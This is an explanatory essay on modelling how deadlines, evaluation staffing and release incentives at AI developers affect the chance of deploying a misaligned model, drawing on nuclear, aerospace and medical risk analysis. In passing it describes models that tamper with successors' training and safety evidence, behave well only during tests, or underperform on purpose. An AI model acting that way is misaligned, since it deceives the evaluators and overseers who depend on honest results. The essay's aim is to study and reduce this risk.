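# Modeling how AI developers' incentives affect the chance of releasing a misaligned model

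## What does it mean for a developer's incentives to cause an unsafe release?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and decide when to release them. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, a tendency to act against its developer's intentions. The tests are imperfect, and the people who run them and act on the results work for a business with deadlines, a budget and competitors. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries faced a comparable problem decades ago and developed probabilistic risk analysis (PRA), which splits an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. One form of PRA, System-Action-Management (SAM), extends the calculation to include managers' decisions. The question is whether these methods can represent how deadlines, the staffing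 of safety tests and the rewards for release change the chance that an AI developer releases a misaligned model.

### Misses and overrides

A misaligned deployment occurs when a company releases to the public, or uses internally, a model with a serious tendency to act against its developer's intentions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects the near-term danger from misaligned models to lie mostly inside AI companies, where a model that staff rely on heavily could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. Internal models may also get less scrutiny. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026).

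The definition depends on the model's tendencies, so a company that released a seriously misaligned model would have made a misaligned deployment even if no damage followed. The term excludes harm that a model does during testing, before anyone has decided to release it.

After evaluating a model's safety, the developer decides whether to put it into use. This release decision can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, a misaligned model passes evaluation because the tests did not reveal the problem. In an override, the evaluation reveals the problem, but the developer releases the model anyway.

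*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes something close to a miss. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This was a mild case because monitoring caught the problem early, but the evaluation had still failed to catch it before staff got access.

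An override is harder for outsiders to see, and it need not involve a cover-up or a broken rule. Executives may think the evidence is weak or that the benefits outweigh the risk. An override can also be hard to distinguish from a miss. Suppose a model does badly on a test, then passes after engineers retrain it. The release is sound if the retraining removed the tendency behind the bad result, but if it only taught the model to behave well during tests, the second evaluation has produced a miss.

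### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The developer has therefore usually made one release decision, to let employees use the model, before the public gets access.

The evidence comes from evaluations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests, and staff decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, can ask for slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. Most of these evaluations measure a model's abilities. To learn how it tends to behave, OpenAI relies on fixed sets of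 tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment. OpenAI acknowledges shortcomings in each of these methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

Some of the testers are outsiders or AI systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, had begun assessing its models and safeguards from within the company. Developers are also handing more of the checking to AI systems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn, in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, that human operators may struggle to understand and verify such oversight.

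At OpenAI, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. A Safeguards Report then describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against it and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees major releases, and OpenAI (2025) told governments that the committee can delay one over unresolved safety concerns.

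At launch, the company publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and their results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds a formal model report and a rule against deploying any model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Some of these steps may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

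At Anthropic, by contrast, experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and the riskier internal ones. Individual releases come with system cards. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, criticise the draft report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

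At both companies, specialists gather evidence and executives decide. A miss occurs during the specialists' work, while an override occurs mostly when the executives make their decision.

The rules for internal use are looser than those for public release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents for internal use only if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, so a model can be in use for weeks before outsiders read anything about it.

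### What managers set

A frontline error is a mistake or shortcut by the people who do the work, in this case those who train, test and approve models. A management factor is something managers set, such as deadlines, budgets, staffing or pay, that changes how likely frontline errors are.

Schedule pressure means having too little time for the work that people must do before a planned release. A tester with four days for two weeks' work will run the quick automated tests and drop the long ones, and so will miss a fault that appears only after many hours of autonomous work. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month limit, and that the extra days had improved them. It lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation", according to the published history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Elicitation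 is the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. The deadline in that case came from the safety policy itself, not a launch. The entry is evidence that one developer expected haste to reduce quality, but it doesn't measure by how much.

Evaluation staffing means the number, skill and independence of the people and AI agents who test a model for safety. How they are organised matters too. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety. Constantin gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) and adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Even with the same headcount, dividing the work this way could plausibly cause evaluators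 to miss signs of misalignment. For example, one group might notice that a model behaves oddly in a hacking test, and another that it does suspiciously badly on biology questions. Each group might dismiss its own finding, when someone who saw both might have investigated.

A release incentive is what a person or company gains by releasing, or loses by delaying. It leads most directly to an override, as when executives approve a release despite a worrying but ambiguous report because a rival is about to launch. Anthropic has written that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version says the company would strongly consider a pause, but Anthropic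 no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival.

This reasoning may be correct, since the world could be worse off if only one company paused. But a company with a great deal to lose from delay would also find it the easiest view to believe, and its executives may not be able to tell whether they believe it because of the argument or because of what the company could lose. As a partial check, Anthropic's rules require the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

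The factors also affect one another. A company that gains a lot from an early launch will set an early date, which leaves testers less time. An incentive can therefore cause testers to miss misalignment without anyone choosing to ignore a warning.

### Risk analysis in a garage

To illustrate the vocabulary of PRA, suppose a garage inspects 1,000 cars a year and 50 of them have dangerous brakes. The probability that a given car has dangerous brakes is 50 in 1,000, or 0.05. The mechanic finds the fault in 40 of those 50 cars, so the probability of finding the fault, given that the brakes are dangerous, is 0.8. This is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given another. For an AI developer, the equivalent is the detection probability, the chance that evaluation reveals a serious problem, given that the model has one.

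Of the 40 owners who hear the bad news, 4 need the car that evening and drive it home anyway. So 14 dangerous cars return to the road, 10 through misses and 4 through overrides. For any one car the probability is

0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.014.

A fault tree works backwards from the outcome to avoid, called the top event. Here the top event is a dangerous car on the road. For that to happen, the brakes must be bad AND either the mechanic must miss the fault OR the owner must drive off despite the warning. An event tree works forwards, here from a car arriving with bad brakes. It branches on whether the mechanic finds the fault, then on what the owner does. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale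 use of both kinds of tree.

The garage's manager appears in neither tree, but can be represented in an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are uncertain events or decisions and whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The number of minutes the manager allows per car becomes a node, with an arrow to "mechanic finds the fault". If cutting inspections from 30 minutes to 15 lowers the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the mechanic misses 20 of the 50 bad cars and finds 30. If one in ten warned owners still drives off, that adds 3 more. Although the manager never works on the cars, the decision raises the number of dangerous cars put on the road each year from 14 to 23.

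An incentive can cause an unsafe release in the same sense. If the deadline or the bonus changes while the model stays the same, the probability of deploying a misaligned model changes.

Such an arrow is a claim about what would happen if somebody intervened, and past records can be misleading about that. For example, if garages with long inspections attracted old cars, they might release a larger number of dangerous cars than garages with short inspections do, even though longer inspections help. Records of AI testing can mislead in the same way, because a developer may well reserve its longest tests for the models that already worry its staff. Jackson and colleagues credit Judea Pearl with the mathematics for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. Pearl also formalised Bayesian networks, which are influence diagrams without the decisions.

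### Which decisions a model could inform

Barrett and Baum argue in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017) that the point of risk analysis is its potential to inform decisions. The manager of the hasty garage could go back to 30-minute inspections, which would keep 9 of the 23 dangerous cars off the road, or hold the keys of every car that fails, which would stop 3. Longer inspections would also raise overrides from 3 to 4, because more owners would get a warning they can ignore.

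An AI developer has similar choices. A minimum testing period or a larger evaluation team reduces misses but does little to stop an executive who already knows about the bad result. Changing how the company pays managers, say by holding back part of a bonus until a model has run safely for a year, affects overrides and perhaps launch dates. A regulator with few inspectors should have them examine test records and staffing if most of the risk comes from misses, or ask who recommended what and who approved the release if most of it comes from overrides.

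The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define it. They also caution that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is far more realistic for brakes than for a general-purpose AI model. Deadlines, headcounts and bonuses are more familiar than the ways such a model might fail, and they may matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

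## How do safety engineers link management decisions to frontline errors?

In the garage example, the manager affected the number of dangerous cars only through the minutes allowed for an inspection, which changed the mechanic's chance of finding a fault. Accidents in reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft usually involve more people and more steps. Classical PRA handles the physical parts of such systems well, but it tends to stop at the broken component or the operator's mistake, leaving out why the component was in poor condition or why the operator was tired. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) extended the calculation to include managers' decisions.

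### From the failure back to the managers

An analyst using SAM works backwards from the accident. The analyst first does an ordinary PRA of the system, which identifies the combinations of events that lead to failure and estimates their probabilities. Next, the analyst finds the people who run or maintain each part and asks which of their actions change those probabilities. These include good actions as well as errors. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the example of the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Finally, the analyst asks which management decisions about hiring, pay, training, time or money make those actions more or less likely.

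Paté-Cornell considers it more useful to analyze events backward, from the accident to the managers' decisions, while acknowledging that they occur in the opposite order. One reason may be that managers make many decisions, and starting from the failure shows which are worth examining.

Write M for a management decision and A for a possible set of actions by the staff. The probability of failure under that decision is then

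P(failure given M) = Σ P(failure given A) × P(A given M),

where Σ means that the analyst adds up the products for every possible A. In the hurried garage, where M is a 15-minute inspection, the mechanic misses bad brakes with probability 0.4, and the car then certainly returns to the road. With probability 0.6 the mechanic finds the fault, and the owner drives off anyway one time in ten. The sum is 1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46, or 23 of the 50 dangerous cars, as before.

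Under the ordinary rules of probability, the formula's first factor would be P(failure given A and M). SAM drops the M, which assumes that management affects the system only through the listed actions. If the garage's manager also bought cheaper brake pads, cars would be more dangerous however well the mechanic inspected them, and the formula would leave out that effect. The analyst could add the choice of pads to A, but only if they thought of it.

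The other factor, P(A given M), depends on how people respond to their managers. Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer four models of this response, which they illustrate with a hypothetical case of transporting hazardous materials. Three are alternative accounts of how a person forms an intention. Suppose a truck driver is running late and has to decide whether to check the brakes before a mountain road. In the rational model, the driver weighs the time saved against the risk of a crash or a penalty and picks the better option. In the bounded rationality model, the driver considers only a few options and settles for one that seems good enough. In the rule-following model, the driver does what the manual or habit prescribes. The fourth model covers execution, since a driver who intends to check the brakes may do it badly.

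The choice of model affects what a manager should do. A bonus for punctuality changes the rational driver's calculation but may have little effect on a driver who follows the manual, whereas a new checklist might mainly affect the second driver. Murphy and Paté-Cornell list incentives among their management factors, together with training, procedures and the criteria for selecting staff, so SAM could represent something like a release incentive from the start. A later extension gives incentives a larger role by using principal-agent theory, the economics of getting other people to act on one's behalf.

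### A tanker adrift

The standard illustration of SAM is an oil tanker that loses propulsion. The National Academies, which advise the US government, used this example in *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, part of their review of a tanker-risk study in Alaska.

At the first level, the engine stops and the ship drifts. The crew may fail to control the drift, the ship may run aground, and the hull may break open and release oil. The analyst estimates the probability of each event given the earlier events, the ship's speed and location, and the weather. The second level adds what people do. Poor maintenance makes a loss of propulsion more likely, and a skilled captain and crew are better at controlling the drift and avoiding the rocks. At the third level, limits on time and budget affect the quality of maintenance, and personnel management affects the skill of the crew.

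The Academies give no probabilities for the example, so the following ones are invented. A well-maintained tanker loses propulsion on 1 voyage in 1,000 and a badly maintained one on 5. Once adrift, a skilled crew runs aground 5% of the time and an unskilled crew 20%. With a full maintenance budget, 10% of voyages take place on badly maintained ships, and with a tight budget 40% do. Careful hiring leaves 10% of crews unskilled, and hasty hiring leaves 50%. Here A has four possible values, since maintenance can be good or bad and the crew skilled or unskilled. Adding up the four products for each pair of management decisions gives these results:

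| Maintenance budget | Hiring | Groundings per 100,000 voyages |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Careful | 9.1 |
| Tight | Careful | 16.9 |
| Full | Hasty | 17.5 |
| Tight | Hasty | 32.5 |

Either cost-saving measure alone nearly doubles the number of groundings. Together they multiply it by about three and a half, because one makes breakdowns more common and the other makes each breakdown more dangerous. A manager who looked at each measure separately would underestimate their combined effect.

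The example also shows how SAM's central assumption can fail. The Academies treat the ship's speed as an outside circumstance, like the weather. But a company short of time may also press its captains to sail faster, and a faster ship may be harder to keep off the rocks. Schedule pressure could then cause an accident even if maintenance and skill were unaffected. To model this effect, the analyst would have to move speed to the second level and draw an arrow to it from the company's schedule.

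The Alaskan study simply assumed that human error caused 80% of the risk and technical failure the other 20%. The Academies object that almost any failure leads back to a human decision if traced far enough, and that the proportions vary greatly between systems. This split can also count the same error twice, once as a maintenance mistake and again as the engine failure it caused.

David Embrey's 1992 model, MACHINE, also links management to accidents through layers of influence. Human errors, hardware failures and outside events cause the accident directly. Conditions such as training and procedures affect how likely the errors are, and company policies affect those conditions.

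The Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM) came from the nuclear industry, where staff do most work in standard sequences of tasks, such as planning, carrying out and checking a repair. Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994), in *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*, used the quality of the organisation and its work processes to recalculate the probabilities of minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just enough to cause an accident. The recalculation matters most when one department looks after several safeguards. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each fails on 1 demand in 100, and an accident requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 demand in 10,000. But suppose one crew maintains both pumps and works badly a tenth of the time. If each pump's failure rate is 5.5% after bad work and 0.5% after good work, each still fails on 1 demand in 100 overall,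 but both fail on more than 3 in 10,000. Two safety tests of an AI model would likewise offer less protection than they seem to if the same overstretched team ran both.

### Tired, untrained and unsupervised anaesthetists

The most detailed numbers come from surgery. *Patient risk in anesthesia* (Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues, 1996) covers healthy patients anaesthetised by qualified doctors in modern hospitals. Anaesthesia killed these patients or left them with brain damage in roughly 1 operation in 10,000.

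The team began with seven events that can start an accident, such as a breathing tube coming loose or a doctor inserting it into the gullet by mistake. It estimated how often most of them happen from an Australian database of voluntary reports by anaesthetists. Experts judged that doctors reported only about a tenth of most types of incident, so the team scaled the counts up. It estimated that breathing tubes come loose in about 7 operations in 10,000. If the experts had guessed a twentieth instead, that estimate would have been twice as high.

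After such an event, the anaesthetist has to notice a signal, diagnose the problem and correct it before the patient suffers permanent harm. The team represented the patient's decline and the anaesthetist's response with a Markov model, which moves forward in five-second steps. At each step, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation. A loose breathing tube led to death or brain damage in 1.8% of cases. Over all seven events, the model gave 7.12 accidents per 100,000 operations, close to the recorded rate.

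The team then sorted anaesthetists into ten states, one problem-free and nine with a problem such as fatigue or alcohol abuse. These states take the place of A in SAM's formula. The table groups six of the less important states and shows how much each row contributes to the total.

| State of the anaesthetist | Share of operations | Accidents per 100,000 operations in that state | Contribution to the total of 7.12 |
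|---|---|---|---|
| Free of problems | 53% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Fatigued | 10% | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Experienced but lacking training | 12% | 13.4 | 1.61 |
| Resident without supervision | 4% | 49.0 | 1.96 |
| Six other problems | 21% | 11.2 on average | 2.34 |

Residents are doctors still training in the specialty. Unsupervised residents handled 4% of operations but accounted for more than a quarter of the risk.

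To estimate what a policy would achieve, the team asked experts how it would change the shares in the second column. The experts thought one compulsory day of simulator training a year would cut the number of experienced doctors who lack training by 75%, lowering their share of operations from 12% to 3%. The model moves the other 9% into the problem-free row, where the accident rate is 0.67 per 100,000 instead of 13.4. The reduction is 0.09 × (13.4 − 0.67), or about 1.15 accidents per 100,000 operations, which is 16% of 7.12.

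By the same arithmetic, closer supervision of residents, which the experts expected to halve the number working unsupervised, would reduce the risk by 14%. Limits on time on duty, which they expected to halve fatigue, would reduce it by 6%. The paper gives the duty limit as 12 consecutive hours in its discussion but 24 in its description of the policies. Recertification, a regular test of every practising anaesthetist, would reduce the risk most because it would catch several problems at once. The reduction would be 23% if doctors took the test every five years and 29% if they took it every three. Random tests for drugs and alcohol, the problems that had most worried the researchers at the start, would reduce the risk by only 1% and 2% respectively.

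Most of the inputs were expert judgements. The counts of incidents and the overall accident rate came from records. Experts, mainly two doctors, estimated the reporting rates, how fast patients deteriorate and doctors respond, how common most of the problems are, how much each problem impairs a doctor, and what each policy would do. Paté-Cornell, Lakats and colleagues (1997), in *Anesthesia Patient Risk*, call the work a pilot study of whether such an analysis is feasible.

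The model's agreement with the recorded accident rate is weaker support than it looks, because the team adjusted the experts' estimates until the total was consistent with the statistics. Many combinations of fatigue, poor training and bad supervision would produce the same total but favour different policies. The main experts thought, for instance, that an unsupervised resident was ten times as likely as the average anaesthetist to put the tube in the gullet, but several experts from the Australian project thought this too high. If the accident rate for unsupervised residents were half the figure in the table and everything else stayed the same, closer supervision would reduce the risk by about 8% instead of 14%.

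The study also left out schedule pressure. Paté-Cornell and colleagues note that even a problem-free anaesthetist may make bad decisions because of "production pressures" from the hospital, but in their model management can affect patients only by changing how many doctors are in each state. The study therefore gives an AI developer a way to calculate the effect of deadlines, but no estimate of its size.

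### Spit in the glue

A study of the space shuttle looked at people working against a deadline. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA asked Paté-Cornell to analyse part of the shuttle. She chose the heat shield, according to *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003), because she expected NASA to concentrate on the cause of the Challenger accident. About 25,000 black tiles, glued to the shuttle's aluminium skin, protected it from the heat of re-entry.

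With Paul Fischbeck, then a graduate student, Paté-Cornell divided the surface into zones. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, published in 1994, lists the four probabilities that they needed for each zone:

- a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because the glue is weak
- neighbouring tiles follow it
- hot gas burns through the skin at the gap
- the burn-through destroys something the shuttle cannot do without

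Combining these over the whole surface, they estimated that tile failure would destroy a shuttle on about 1 flight in 1,000, roughly a tenth of the total risk per flight. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, so an average tile in that group was about 30 times as dangerous as an average tile outside it. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas.

NASA could use a map of the critical tiles immediately, because its procedures already required technicians to inspect 10% of the tiles in detail before each flight. Inspecting a random 10% would cover about 10% of the risk, while inspecting the same number from the critical group would cover more than half.

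The evidence on debris was fairly direct. The two researchers overlaid maps of the damage from 33 flights and found a cluster of hits under the right wing, which they traced to insulating foam that had come loose from the external fuel tank. Tile failure had never destroyed a shuttle, so for the later steps they had to estimate burn-through and its consequences from engineering knowledge and judgement. Paté-Cornell recalled in 2025 that one reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", meaning missions lost to tile failure.

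In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes what she learned from the technicians who maintained the space shuttle's tiles at Kennedy Space Center. NASA paid them a little less than machinists and other technicians, so they tended to move to other jobs, and the crews lost experienced people. They were also under considerable pressure to get the shuttle ready for its next flight. At least one had started spitting in the glue to make it cure faster, which may have caused the bond to soften again sooner than it should. Technicians had also found a few tiles with very weak bonds during maintenance. Such tiles could pass the standard test, a pull of 10 pounds per square inch, and still come off when debris hit them or the shuttle vibrated strongly.

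One might fear a similar sequence at an AI developer, in which a deadline encourages a shortcut, the shortcut creates a defect, and the defect passes inspection. But the technician's spit is an anecdote, and nobody knows how many tiles it affected. The study calculated that better maintenance, mainly inspecting the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the foam, could reduce the tile risk by about 70%, to roughly 1 flight in 3,300. That figure does not isolate the effect of longer deadlines or better pay.

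NASA later raised the technicians' wages, which reduced turnover, and Kennedy used the map to decide which tiles to inspect first. Johnson Space Center, which set the maintenance procedures, concluded that the study gave it no reason to change them. In *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (Stanford Magazine, 2003), Paté-Cornell said that, as she understood it, engineers at a third NASA centre had reinforced the foam's attachment, but in 2025 she wrote that NASA had not made this improvement. When the shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam struck its left wing, and Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew. The foam seems to have first hit the carbon panels on the wing's edge, which the study had mostly left out, so the accident supported the concern about foam more than any particular estimate for the tiles.

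### Conditioning and intervening

The National Academies warn that the arrows in these diagrams represent the order in which the analyst conditions the probabilities, "and not causality". In the invented tanker example, ships with a full maintenance budget have 14 breakdowns per 10,000 voyages, 5 of them on badly maintained ships. Learning of a breakdown therefore raises the probability that the ship was badly maintained from 10% to 36%. An analyst could draw the arrow from breakdown to maintenance, attach these probabilities to it and describe exactly the same voyages, even though causing a breakdown would not change how well the ship had been maintained.

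Either direction works for estimating how many ships will break down under present policies. Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder because records can be misleading, as with the garages that attract old cars. Suppose that companies with full maintenance budgets have 12 fewer breakdowns per 10,000 voyages than companies with tight ones, but also buy newer ships. If the ships' age accounts for half of the gap, giving an old tanker a full budget will prevent only 6 breakdowns per 10,000 voyages.

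Judea Pearl's notation for interventions keeps the two quantities apart. P(A given M) is the probability of certain actions in places where managers happen to have made decision M, whereas P(A given do(M)) is their probability if someone imposes that decision and changes nothing else. A forecast of a policy's effect needs

P(failure given do(M)) = Σ P(failure given A) × P(A given do(M)).

For this to hold, the decision must still affect the system only through A. A must also have the same effect when a policy causes it as it had in the cases the analyst used to estimate P(failure given A).

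The anaesthesia team asked its experts a causal question: how much less often would anaesthetists be fatigued if hospitals enforced a limit on working hours? The model also assumes that doctors who take the simulator course become as safe as colleagues who never had a problem, which would cut their accident rate to a twentieth of what it was. This condition is harder to satisfy. Paté-Cornell and colleagues accept that only a rigorous course, taken by almost everyone, would have the effect they calculated. If the doctors' accident rate fell only halfway to that level, the benefit would be 8% instead of 16%.

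A limit on working hours could also affect patients in ways the model omits. The team mentions that shift work may disturb doctors' body clocks and that more frequent handovers may cause communication failures, although a newly arrived doctor sometimes notices a problem the previous one missed. The true benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than 6%, and a closer estimate of fatigue alone would not show which. For an AI developer, the corresponding causal question is how much more often the same testers would find a serious problem in the same model if managers delayed its launch by two weeks.

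## What would such a model look like for an AI developer?

Forecasting what two more weeks of testing would achieve requires a model that includes the launch date as a variable. Many published models of AI risk include developers, usually as the makers of a dangerous system or as competitors in a race, but these models seldom include the managers and testers inside the company.

### Where developers appear in existing models

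Most risk models start from the AI system. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the hazard is often a capability or tendency of the model, and the analyst traces the steps from there to the harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. An assessor using its workbook considers what the system can do, what it knows and what it can access, traces how each of these could lead to harm in society, and places the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, for example an order of magnitude wide. Broad bands make sense because accident records are lacking. But a launch date is not a property of the system, so the assessor would treat a rushed evaluation, if at all, as a weakness in the evidence rather than as an event with its own probability.

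Part of the reason may be an early choice about what to borrow from other industries. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people. Koessler and Schuett left out techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, though they noted that these might become more relevant. Running a standard set of tests before every release is now a routine task of this kind. Koessler and Schuett also thought that fault trees and event trees alone might be too simple for catastrophes with political and economic causes.

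One early model includes the research process. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself far beyond human ability. Six conditions must all hold, and one is that people fail to give the AI safe goals. They might fail because nobody tries, the theory behind the method is wrong, the programmers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each of these five failures can occur before the AI begins to improve itself or while it is doing so. The tree repeats the resulting ten possibilities for each of three approaches to safe goals, which gives 30 points where a decision to encourage safety research could change a probability. The tree also includes decisions about review boards, which could stop a risky project or require it to contain its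 AI.

Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities, because many of the quantities were too uncertain. In places they were also unsure how the events combine, so they marked those junctions "AND/OR?". The choice between AND and OR can change the estimated risk a lot. Suppose safety measures taken before and during self-improvement each fail 30% of the time, independently. The AI then turns out unsafe in 9% of cases if either measure is enough, but in 51% if both have to work.

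Bad implementation is a frontline error, but nothing in the tree makes it more likely when a company is rushing. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum describe the risk as a race in which society must develop safety measures before it develops superintelligence. They don't connect that race to any one company's launch date. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) later mapped the hypotheses in the wider debate about catastrophic AI risk, using software that can take probability estimates.

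Two other works look at the decision to deploy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts deployments of a catastrophically misaligned AI by questions such as whether the developers failed to recognise the misalignment and whether they permitted the deployment. This is close to the distinction between a miss and an override. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates what decision-makers believe about a system's alignment from the benefits and drawbacks they see in deploying it. They might, for instance, deploy a system they suspect is misaligned because it would make money in the short term or because they expect to contain any misbehaviour. These distinctions help an analyst decide which probabilities to ask for, but the analyst would still have to connect those probabilities to incentives such as a deadline or a bonus.

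### Ceilings, deadlines and races

Economists have been more explicit about time and incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses about the simplest possible link between schedule and risk. In its model, an AI is almost certainly misaligned if deployed immediately, and the chance that it is aligned approaches certainty as safety research continues, with each extra month adding less than the one before.

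Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper from November, gives time a more detailed role. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to limit both the danger of AI development and the delay to it. The danger takes the form of a hazard rate, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it already:

hazard = [h + k × pace] × e^(−S).

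Here h is the danger of having the current model in use, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, the pace is how fast the developer takes those steps, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard. At full speed, the hazard climbs over 18 months from 0.0047 a month, a risk of about 0.5% a month, to 1.20 a month, which would mean a risk of about 70% if it lasted a month. The regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, a risk of 4.8% a month, and allows no stage of development to be delayed by more than 12 months.

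A company can respect both limits only if its safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of merely having the final model in use would be about 57 times the ceiling. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17.2 of its 30 months to bring the danger down to the ceiling. So if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can satisfy both limits.

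A safety engineer would recognise the deadline in Gan's model, which limits the time for work that makes the system safer. But Gan assumes that the company follows the regulator's rule, and treats testing as one part of safety research. The model doesn't include a test result that an executive could act on or ignore.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), from the same month, models how competition between AI companies affects the probability of catastrophe. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A faster company is more likely to win the market but bears only part of the extra danger it creates. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under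 a common limit that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. If every company instead kept racing but raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The result is therefore a calculation of how strong competition would have to be, not evidence that it is that strong. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so the desire to win has to account for the rest.

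In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a regulator. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, and when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium because at least one firm would gain by changing course. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until deployment, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds.

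The companies in these models choose how fast to develop AI, whereas *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a choice closer to a release decision. A developer decides how long to give defenders of computer systems early access to an AI model before everyone else gets it, weighing the benefit against what the company loses by waiting. Landolt and colleagues point out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind govern whether to release a model but leave the timing unmodelled. The harm they consider comes from hackers who use the AI, so their analysis doesn't need to include whether testers would notice that the AI itself was misaligned.

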